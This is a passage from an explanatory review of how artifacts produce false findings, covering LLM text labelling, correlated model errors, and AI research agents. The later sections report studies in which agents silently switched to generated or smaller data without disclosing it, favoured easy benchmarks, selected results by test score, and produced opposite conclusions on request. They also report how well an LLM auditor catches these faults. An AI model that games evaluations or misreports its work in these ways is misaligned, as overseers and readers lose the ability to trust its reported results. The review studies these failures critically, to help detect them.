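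Da's general rule is much weaker, because failures in studies that a critic has selected cannot establish that every robust result is obvious. Beelen and colleagues found that Liberal papers were over-represented in the British Newspaper Archive. The result is robust, since anyone can repeat the count, and few users would have guessed it. It describes a collection, however, and Da was mainly concerned with the meaning of literature. But results also tend to look obvious once people have heard them, and confirming a common belief has some value when the belief might have been wrong. Three years before Da's essay, Schmidt had called the complaint that large-scale text analysis finds nothing new "frequently misguided", while conceding that such work often fails to offer new ways of understanding texts.

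### Should researchers clean away the noise?

Some humanists object to treating noise only as an obstacle. *Interpretable Outputs* (2021) argues that researchers should examine noise and ambiguity, because tidy data can hide whatever is unusual or troubling. It builds on an essay by Katie Rawson and Trevor Muñoz, who called data cleaning a "diversity-hiding trick". It also distinguishes explanation, which can leave an ambiguity in the data unresolved, from interpretation, which often begins with the ambiguity. Even when a program's accuracy score is high, readers therefore need the weights and probabilities behind its classifications, and the cases that fit badly, to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

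This is good advice for anyone looking for artifacts, because they often first show up in the odd cases, as with the reversed X-rays at Mount Sinai. Schmidt exposed Syuzhet's faulty assumption in a similar way, by redrawing the curves on a circular graph, which joins the end of a novel to its beginning and makes the distortion obvious. Schmidt added that the assumption might suit situation comedies, because channels show the episodes in any order and each one should leave things roughly as it found them.

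The advice is less useful when the noise is a known error. If a program has read blank cells as zeros, for example, a researcher should correct the values rather than interpret them, and keep the original file so that others can check the correction.

*Interpretable Outputs* also divides computational work into playful criticism and empirical work. In playful criticism, a program transforms a text to prompt a new reading, and nobody expects to prove the reading wrong. Empirical work makes claims about data and has to meet statistical standards. Jockers once defended Syuzhet partly by saying that the work had "an interpretive dimension". That is a fair defence of a curve used to prompt a rereading of a particular novel. But the claim that novels in general share six shapes is empirical, so it needs statistical evidence.

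### How accurate are an AI agent's interpretations?

Reports by AI research agents also become less reliable when they interpret the patterns they find. In the test of Kosmos described earlier, Mitchener and colleagues sorted the statements into those from data analysis, those from the scientific literature, and syntheses, which interpreted the two together. Experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

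| Type of statement | Share accurate | Number accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages, and the last column shows the whole numbers that fit them. With only 19 syntheses, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. The syntheses were wrong almost three times as often as the statements from data analysis, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if all the statements were independent. Statements from the same report may share a mistake, so the true uncertainty is greater.

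The overall figure of 79.4% is a poor guide to whether a report's conclusions are right, because fewer than a fifth of the graded statements were syntheses. The grades for syntheses probably also depended more on the expert's judgement, since a synthesis often has no single calculation to repeat. The experts graded only Kosmos reports, so the figures cannot show whether human scientists overreach less.

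Two of the discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues describe show where an interpretation can go beyond the data. In one, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice in a protective, hibernation-like state. Its estimates for the 15 leading chemicals were almost identical to those of human researchers (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. But the measurements covered only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain was making or using it. Mitchener and colleagues therefore say the conclusion about new production is not definitive.

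In the other discovery, Kosmos and human analysts both found that people with a genetic tendency to higher levels of the protein SOD2 had less scarring of the heart. Each analysis identified 32 proteins with a significant effect, and 31 were the same. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. Current databases contain no predicted site of this kind at that position. The match between the two analyses is strong evidence that the pattern is in the data, but it does not support the proposed mechanism.

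## Are labels assigned by language models safe to draw conclusions from?

Language models can label texts by theme, tone or viewpoint, much as human coders do. They avoid some weaknesses of word counts and topic models, but their labels can still show a difference that does not exist if the model makes more mistakes on older texts, or on texts about one group of people. This can happen even when average accuracy is high. The best protection is a random sample of texts that people have labelled carefully, though it only helps to the extent that those people are right.

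### From texts to a table of labels

Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, describes the usual workflow. Researchers start with a question and divide their material into units, such as sentences or articles. They write a codebook that defines each category and gives examples and borderline cases. A program then sends each unit to the model separately, along with the instructions, because earlier answers in a chat can influence later ones. The program stores the answers in a table, and the researchers run ordinary statistics on it.

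A model produces a label the same way it produces any other text. In an example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), a prompt asks whether a student's goal is specific or vague. The model generates the most probable continuation, and that word becomes the label. The label is therefore a prediction, although it looks like any other entry in the table.

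A researcher using a language model defines the concept before the software processes any texts, unlike with a topic model. The language model can also use context. It may correctly label Paris in a passage of *Madame Bovary* as a place the heroine only dreams of, which a count of place names would miss. Older text classifiers could use context too, but they needed hand-labelled examples for every new task. A language model often needs only instructions, and Karjus cites studies in which this cut labelling time to roughly a tenth.

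A small classifier built for one task can be more accurate than a general language model. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with a small classifier built to recognise emotions. On a standard set of modern texts, the classifier was right 82% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 59% of the time.

Karjus argues that the new tools expand what researchers can measure but mostly don't change how measurements support claims about culture. If a category becomes more common over time, a researcher still has to ask which texts are in the sample, whether the coding worked equally well in every period, and what the total was. Misread words and a shifting mix of genres can therefore distort a model's labels just as they distort word counts.

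### How unequal errors create a finding

Suppose 20% of the texts in each of two periods express some attitude, and a model finds every one of them. It also wrongly marks some of the other texts: 15% in the early period, perhaps because it misunderstands older language, and 5% in the later one. The share it marks is:

share marked = true share + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

This gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32% for the early period and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24% for the later one. The attitude seems to have declined by a quarter, although its true share stayed at 20%. Yet the model labelled 88% of the early texts and 96% of the later ones correctly. With equal numbers of texts in each period, its overall accuracy is 92%, which many readers would find reassuring.

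Equal error rates do less damage because they can shrink a real difference but cannot create one. If the false-positive rate were 10% in both periods, the model would mark 28% of the texts in each, so the level would be wrong but there would be no false trend.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed the same thing with 10,000 simulated patient records. In the simulation, a new antibiotic raised the log-odds of a bad reaction by 1.0. Labels from an annotator that made random mistakes and was right 85% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other annotators were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed reactions to the new drug and the other mostly missed reactions to the old one. Their labels gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true value than the less accurate annotator's.

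*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to the variables under study. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the measured difference can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, which happens when every error pushes it in the same direction. Many real effects are smaller than that.

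### One dataset, eight models

Yang and Wang also repeated two published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from eight language models. The first was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American elementary schools, in which trained graders had scored pupils' essays. The graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44. Each model's scores also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. A model's agreement with the graders was a poor predictor of how close its estimate came to theirs. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while the model with the largest effect had a correlation of 0.65.

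The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original researchers used labels from paid online workers and found that it did, by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight gave the opposite one, so the choice of model alone can reverse a conclusion. Any two sets of labels differed on 29% to 66% of the news fragments. The online workers may also have made mistakes, so the comparison cannot establish which answer is right.

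### How often do model labels lead to a wrong conclusion?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use that name for any wrong conclusion caused by how a researcher sets up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, on topics including political ideology, misinformation and humour. For each task, they ran 18 models with five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

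They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels. The table shows some of the results:

| Source of labels | Found an effect where human labels showed none | Missed an effect | Reversed an effect | Overall risk |
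|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (a very small model) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is an average that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. The first column is the most worrying for anyone ruling out artifacts, because a sound test at the usual threshold should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

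Someone who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. The choice of combination could also hide real effects in 98.1% of cases and reverse them in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses. These figures are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. But an honest researcher or AI research agent who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking result runs a similar risk. Baumann and colleagues kept the models' randomness setting at zero, so the figures do not include variation from that source.

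Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold for significance, where error rates approached 70%. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied widely by task, and for some models it was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology. More accurate labels generally lowered the risk, but one task had a 50% risk despite an accuracy score of 93%. Tasks on which human coders agreed well were no safer than others.

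Prompt details accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the statistical model explained. This is weak evidence that wording is unimportant, because the model explained only 15% of the total variation. A better prompt may also help by raising accuracy, which the analysis counted separately.

The 31% figure is not a good estimate of the risk today. GPT-4o is several generations old, and the risk fell as models became more capable, though with diminishing returns. The comparison was also strict. When a result is close to the threshold, a few changed labels can move it across, and the result from human labels may itself be due to chance. However, Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier. The finding most likely to hold for newer models is that high accuracy alone does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

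They also compared 21 remedies that use some human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, and keeping the model's labels for the remaining texts, left the false-positive rate at 30% or more. Analysing only 100 human labels, without the model's, lowered it to around 10%. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, the best average result of any method. The explanation is the same as for the vaccination surveys described earlier, in which a small random sample did better than a huge biased one.

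Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduced false positives, in one case to the expected 5%. But they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Using a labelled sample to pick the best model for each task lowered the overall risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

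One of those corrections is design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The model labels every text, and experts label a random sample of them. Each text then gets a corrected label:

corrected label = model label + (R / π) × (human label − model label)

R is 1 if an expert checked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text would be chosen for checking. Unchecked texts keep their model labels, while each checked text gets a correction that also accounts for similar errors among the unchecked texts.

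In the example of the false decline from 32% to 24%, each period has 1,000 texts. Experts check a random 100 from each, so π is 0.1. If the model wrongly marked one of the checked texts, that text's corrected label is 1 + (1/0.1) × (0 − 1) = −9. This value is odd for a single text, but when the labels are added up, it removes that error and nine others like it that nobody checked.

| | Early period | Later period |
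|---|---|---|
| Texts the model marked | 320 | 240 |
| False positives among the 100 checked texts, on average | 12 | 4 |
| Correction to the total | −120 | −40 |
| Corrected total | 200 | 200 |
| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

The correction removes the false decline. The number of false positives in the sample varies by chance, so the corrected share is typically off by about 3 percentage points for the early period and 2 for the later one. If the researchers used only the 100 human labels, the typical error would be nearly 4 points in each period. The model's labels therefore still reduce the error, and they reduce it more where the model is more accurate.

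The example uses the language model's raw answer as the model label. In the full method, a second statistical model, trained on the checked texts, combines that answer with other information to make a better prediction. The correction works even if the predictions are poor, as long as the researchers know π and every text had some chance of being checked. It does not work if they check only texts that look odd or are convenient.

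Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model labelled texts as misinformation or not, with 78% accuracy. The share of misinformation estimated from these labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the method removed the bias, and the interval contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 using the expert labels alone.

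This seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues' finding that human labels alone usually did better, but Egami and colleagues measured the size of the error in an estimate, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance. Johansen and colleagues also note that human labels alone may be more precise when the model's predictions are poor.

Johansen and colleagues tested their correction on tax records of 3,271 people in Stockholm in 1920. They hid each person's sex and had a simple program guess it from first names. Women typically earned about 44% as much as men according to the true records, but 49% according to the guesses, because the program had classed a third of the women as men, which lowered the average income of the supposed men. Correcting the estimate with the true sex of 326 randomly chosen people brought it back to 44%, with a confidence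 interval 36% narrower than the one from those 326 people alone.

### What if the human labels are wrong?

The correction can only move an estimate towards what the human coders would have found. If they misunderstand older texts more often than newer ones, the corrected trend will contain their bias. In Stockholm the records provided a definite answer, but many cultural questions don't have one.

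Johansen and colleagues labelled 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books for six emotions and for irony, and had GPT-5.5 do the same. The model agreed with them on 94% of the emotion labels. But most paragraphs do not express any given emotion, so a model can reach high agreement just by answering "no". On F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony, where 1 is perfect.

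They acknowledge that they cannot prove in advance that their own labels are better than the model's. To support their labels, they studied two of the disputed paragraphs closely and concluded that the model had missed historical context and misread the authors' positions. This is good evidence that the model made mistakes in those two cases, but it does not show what share of the other disagreements were the model's fault.

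A second experiment gives more direct evidence that errors can change with the period. Johansen and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 modern texts in the English of earlier centuries, then ran the small emotion classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply as the style became more archaic. Some of that drop may not be classifier error, because the rewriting may have changed the emotion in some texts. But a drop like this could produce a false trend in a study covering several centuries.

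Karjus therefore recommends checking a model separately for each group or period in a comparison. Oberbichler and Petz, in *Evaluating bias within an epistemological framework for AI-based research in the humanities*, plan such checks for newspapers in several languages. They also warn that a language model trained to avoid offensive language may obscure terms a historian wants to study, such as the moralising or ethnic terms Austrian courts often used to describe defendants in the 1930s.

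The labels can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Like a psychological test, a prompt can fail in two ways. It can miss part of the concept it is meant to measure. If a prompt tells the model to look for a story's moral in explicit statements, the model will miss a moral that the author conveys through what happens to the characters. A prompt can also measure something irrelevant. If the model has to choose the best description of a character's beliefs from a list, it may succeed by matching words in the list to words in the story.

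A random sample of human labels will not expose either fault if the human coders follow the same narrow instructions. A more accurate model also would not have made the plot curves described in the previous section valid, because even a perfect measure of cheerful and gloomy words does not measure plot.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers have several models label each text and take the majority answer. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each label 90% of texts correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on one text in a thousand, and the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. If they all make the same errors, both figures are 10%, which is no better than using one model.

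Different language models make some, but not all, of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

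Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to labelling texts. The models' differences from human ratings were strongly correlated with one another, at around 0.65 for typical models from different companies. This figure may overstate how often models share errors, since a mistake in the human rating would make all the models appear to err in the same direction.

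A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same tempting wrong answer.

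Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two good models give opposite results, as in the study of Russian television, at least one set of labels must be misleading. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may both be applying modern meanings to old words.

Shared errors also limit a newer safeguard that Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. A researcher publishes the full analysis plan, including the prompt, and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can adjust the prompt to suit that model.

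Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which the team assumed was zero. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where calories had no real tendency to be lower on the second day. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in about 73% of cases. The team then preregistered the experiment and waited for a new model to be released. Six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

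The threshold for counting a result as a false effect was low, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. In the diary test, 53 answers out of 100 met it, although a conventional significance test would have required 59, and a shift of three answers can easily vanish by chance. The method is still useful against prompts tuned to a single model, but it offers no protection if the next model misreads older texts in the same way as the last one.

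## How do AI research agents turn artifacts into findings?

When researchers use a language model to label texts, they still decide which texts to use, what to compare and what to conclude. An AI research agent makes most of these decisions itself, and each one can turn an artifact into a finding. The agent may accept a flawed dataset, let test data leak into its work, choose a convenient benchmark or measure, or run many analyses and report only the best. It may also answer from what its language model learned in training instead of from the data. Human researchers make all these mistakes too, but agents produce analyses much faster.

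### Flaws that come with the dataset

People and agents who use machine learning to look for new medicines usually rely on public benchmarks, which are datasets already split into training and test sets. Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber (2026) checked 51 of them in *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies*, counting different splits of the same data separately. The great majority had some molecules in both sets, so a model could get those right from memory. The largest overlap, 4.95% of the dataset, was in a benchmark on how fast liver cells clear drugs. Some benchmarks also gave the same molecule contradictory labels, though never at a rate above 0.74%.

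The effect of repeated molecules on a score depends on their share of the test set. For example, if a program gets 80% of new molecules right and has memorised every repeated one, it will score 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 100 = 81% when 5% of the test molecules are repeats, and 85% when a quarter are. A point or two can change which method ranks first, though it will not make a useless method look good. Schuh and colleagues found that the leading model could change when they changed the make-up of the test set, especially when they added more contradictory labels.

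Removing exact copies can leave close relatives of the test molecules in the training data, so *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) treats leakage as a matter of degree. Schuh and colleagues measured how similar each test molecule was to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49 in the cleanest collection and 0.78 in datasets that pair drugs with proteins. Some overlap is legitimate in the paired datasets, because testing a known drug on a new protein addresses a new question.

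Human researchers have often missed such flaws. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* reports evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 papers that used one molecule-identification benchmark in its first year. *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning* describes duplicate entries that probably inflated the scores in several papers on metabolism by roughly 10%. Replacing a flawed benchmark does not always solve the problem. Chemists introduced LIT-PCBA to fix known faults in older drug-screening benchmarks, but *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) attributes the high scores on it largely to leakage and near-duplicates.

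An agent that downloads one of these datasets can do every later step correctly and still report an inflated result. Its data may also differ from the data behind the published scores its result is compared with. Therapeutics Data Commons, which supplied 22 of the 51 benchmarks, does not publish numbered versions or a detailed list of changes. According to *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, this is probably why nobody can exactly reproduce its published scores, even for perfectly described models.

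### An invented task for testing agents

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, to find out which faults agents add themselves. Both can take a machine-learning problem and return a finished paper. The researchers invented a problem for the test, because the language models' training data might have included the answers to a familiar one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agent has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

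To test for leakage, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the agents. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it could not score much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the test answers had leaked.

Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs, which is impossible on the data it had received. In these runs, and in a fifth with an ordinary score, it had used a smaller sample or generated new data. A sample of the noisy test set would still contain flipped labels, so these high scores probably came from generated data. Agent Laboratory made a similar switch in two runs and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It didn't mention the switch in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes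 left it out of its papers too, so readers of those papers would have taken the scores as results on the original data.

### Convenient benchmarks and measures

Researchers can also make a method look good by testing it where success is easy. Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of their task, from easy to very hard, gave each a random five-letter name and asked each system to pick four. The instructions listed an invented "best score so far" for each version, with higher scores for the easier ones.

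Agent Laboratory took the first four versions on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs (out of 1,000) in which it made a choice. A random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 tries. The order changed from run to run, so this did not favour easy or hard versions. The AI Scientist v2 chose about equally from all five levels of difficulty when the instructions left out the earlier scores. When they included the scores, the easiest level's share of its choices rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Choosing easier versions makes the numbers in a paper look high, but it does not necessarily make the new method look better, because a high earlier score is harder to beat.

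To test how a system chooses its measure, Luo and colleagues defined two kinds of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled some of the test rows so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

Agent Laboratory's choice of measures mostly followed their order in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape measure was lower than the colour measure. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape measure, which was higher each time, but three runs are too few to establish a preference. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs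 it reported neither and used something else, such as the training loss or a measure of its own.

Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse in this. An arbitrary choice does less harm than a biased one because it does not always push results in the same direction. But readers of the paper see only one number and cannot tell that it depended on the order of two lines in a prompt.

### Reporting the best of many results

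A program's test score is a fair estimate of its accuracy only if nobody used that score to choose the program. Suppose an agent tries 20 programs that guess at random between two answers. On a test set of 10,000 items, the best of the 20 will score about 50.9% on average. On 1,000 items it will score about 53%, and on 100 items about 59%. An agent that switches to a smaller dataset to save time makes this problem worse.

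Both systems have a component that compares finished experiments and picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and selected five experiments from each, so that the one with the best scores on the training and validation data also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. (Validation data are a separate set for choosing between programs.) They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. If a system ignored test scores, as it should, its choices would stay the same. The table shows how often each system picked each experiment, in 200 trials per column:

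| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

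The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst experiment about half the time when that experiment had the best test score, but never when it had the worst test score. Once a system uses test scores to choose, it has no fair estimate left to report. Many people would also reject a program with good training scores and a bad test score, because it looks as if it has memorised its training data, but the validation data exist to catch that. People use test scores to choose results too. *A cautionary tale* describes a published program whose makers scored it on the test data after every round of training and reported the best round.

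Choosing the strongest result also favours artifacts. When an agent searches through datasets, subgroups or definitions, its largest estimate is likely to be inflated by a large bias or by chance, and a result that comes from bias may well replicate.

### What newer systems change

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025, and newer language models have replaced the ones they used. A better model would not necessarily fix the selection problem, because the software passes test scores to the component that picks the winner. Developers can fix this by withholding the scores from that component. *MoLRSI* (2026), an agent that designs ways of predicting molecular properties, uses no test results in its search or its final choice. But its five test sets are overlapping parts of the same dataset, so a flaw in how chemists measured or labelled the molecules could affect all five.

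Tests of newer models have found other weaknesses. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 bioinformatics tasks drawn from published research. More than 80% of the failures they examined came from misunderstanding a scientific concept or misusing specialised software. In difficult prediction contests, agents submitted a valid entry more than 60% of the time but almost never did well enough for a medal. They often stopped as soon as they had a solution that ran, and an agent that stops there is unlikely to check whether its result is an artifact.

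### Can an auditor see the problem?

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the finished paper alone, then from the paper plus the agent's logs and code.

| Fault | Faulty projects caught, paper alone | Sound projects wrongly flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
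|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% when it had the logs and code. Logs help expose selective reporting because they list every experiment the agent ran, whereas a paper that presents one experiment looks the same whether the agent ran one or fifty.

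The improved auditor would still raise many false alarms, because fewer than half of the papers in most collections would be faulty. If one project in ten had a given fault, the auditor would flag about 8 faulty projects and 27 sound ones in every 100, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The test may also have been easier than real audits, because Luo and colleagues had to insert some faults by hand, such as leakage, which the agents rarely or never produced.

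Another limit of logs and code is that they record what the agent did with the data, but not how the data came to exist. An auditor could read every line of a correct analysis and still miss duplicate molecules or a biased choice of which newspapers to scan. Even this partial record is often missing. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

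### One survey, two answers

Agents can also reach different results because their users want different ones. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data from a large American health survey of 2017–2018. The survey includes blood levels of vitamin D and a questionnaire that scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. They asked Agent A for an analysis in which people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and Agent B for one that showed no such link.

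Agent A found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. Agent B estimated that they were 0.0005 points higher for every 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions that came from small but defensible choices.

The results conflict less than that once they are in the same units:

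| | Change in symptom score per 10 nmol/L | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Agent B's interval contains Agent A's estimate, so Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that Agent A reported. It is fair to summarize Agent B's result as "no evidence of an association", but not as "no association". Agent A's effect is also tiny. Even a large difference of 50 nmol/L would correspond to only about 0.2 points on a 27-point scale.

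The prompts also determined much of the outcome. Agent A's prompt required it to use the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the survey over- or under-represents, and to adjust for income, education, smoking and several other factors. Agent B's prompt required it to ignore the weights, restrict the sample and adjust for little more than age and sex. Agent B's hypothesis, that vitamin D "is not associated with higher depressive symptom burden", was also worded so loosely that Agent A's result satisfies it.

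The instructions also told each agent to try one more approach if the first did not support its assigned conclusion. With one reported result from each agent, the experiment therefore cannot establish how often agents bend an analysis without such detailed instructions, but it shows how little effort it takes to get a presentable analysis for either side. A reader who saw only Agent A's paper would find a P value of 0.0006 and a sensible list of adjustments, with no sign that the conclusion was chosen before the analysis. Neither analysis could rule out an artifact in the data. For example, depressed people may have lower vitamin D because they spend less time outdoors in the sunlight that raises it.

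### Answers that do not come from the data

An agent may run an analysis and still take its conclusion from what its language model learned in training. To test how well agents could do without data, Nie and colleagues gave them the questions from three data-analysis benchmarks but withheld the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval but by only 40.5% on QRData and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, so the agents kept more than half their original accuracy on the latter two.

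Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since QRData includes multiple-choice questions. Others may have come from general knowledge or from copies of the benchmark in the training data. To build a better test, Nie and colleagues removed every question that at least three of five leading models could answer without the files.

The result means that a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent used the data, though it does not prove that agents ignore data when they have them. This matters more in real research, where no answer key exists. An agent has little reason to question an artifact that agrees with what the model expects, and it may report the expected answer even when the data contradict it. Running the agent again without the data is an easy way to find out which conclusions it would have reached regardless.

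Models can also recall exact measurements. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested 22 leading models on 12 datasets of molecular properties and checked how closely the digits of their answers matched the published values. Recall was common on five datasets, apparently because they were popular, and absent on one chosen for being recent. Recall increased when the models had more room to reason, so a check at a low reasoning setting can miss it. Disguising the molecules reduced recall and changed which models did best. An agent that seems to predict a property well may therefore be recalling the published value.

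### Does a lack of null results mislead agents?

What models learn from the scientific literature may itself have a bias, because researchers publish positive results more often than null results, which find no effect. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI research agents will make this worse. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as:

gap = share of published claims presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

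Chauhan assumes that psychology papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful. When a project repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated, which leaves a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 60 points for drug discovery and 35 points for cancer biology.

In Chauhan's account, an agent can widen the gap at three steps. Its search finds mostly positive papers, its language model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer favors clear and novel claims. Chauhan gives these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18.

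Chauhan calculated that figure using multipliers that were chosen rather than measured, with loose guidance from research on related problems, such as a study in which language models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries of scientific work. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan accepts this and calls the result an index, but it cannot predict how many false findings agents will produce. The starting gap is also uncertain, because a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false.

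Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. An agent that read only the early papers would find consistent support for the theory and might propose new studies based on it. A large multi-lab replication later found little evidence for the effect, but that replication is published, so an agent with a decent search tool should find it. Unpublished null results are a harder problem because no search can find them.

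The direction of Chauhan's argument is still plausible, and it applies to artifacts. Suppose a confound in a popular public dataset produces a link between two variables. Teams publish the link when they find it, but not when they look for it in other datasets and find nothing. An agent that later analyses the same dataset will find the link, search the literature and report that earlier studies support it, although they all rest on the same artifact.

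### Does software give agents a quicker verdict?

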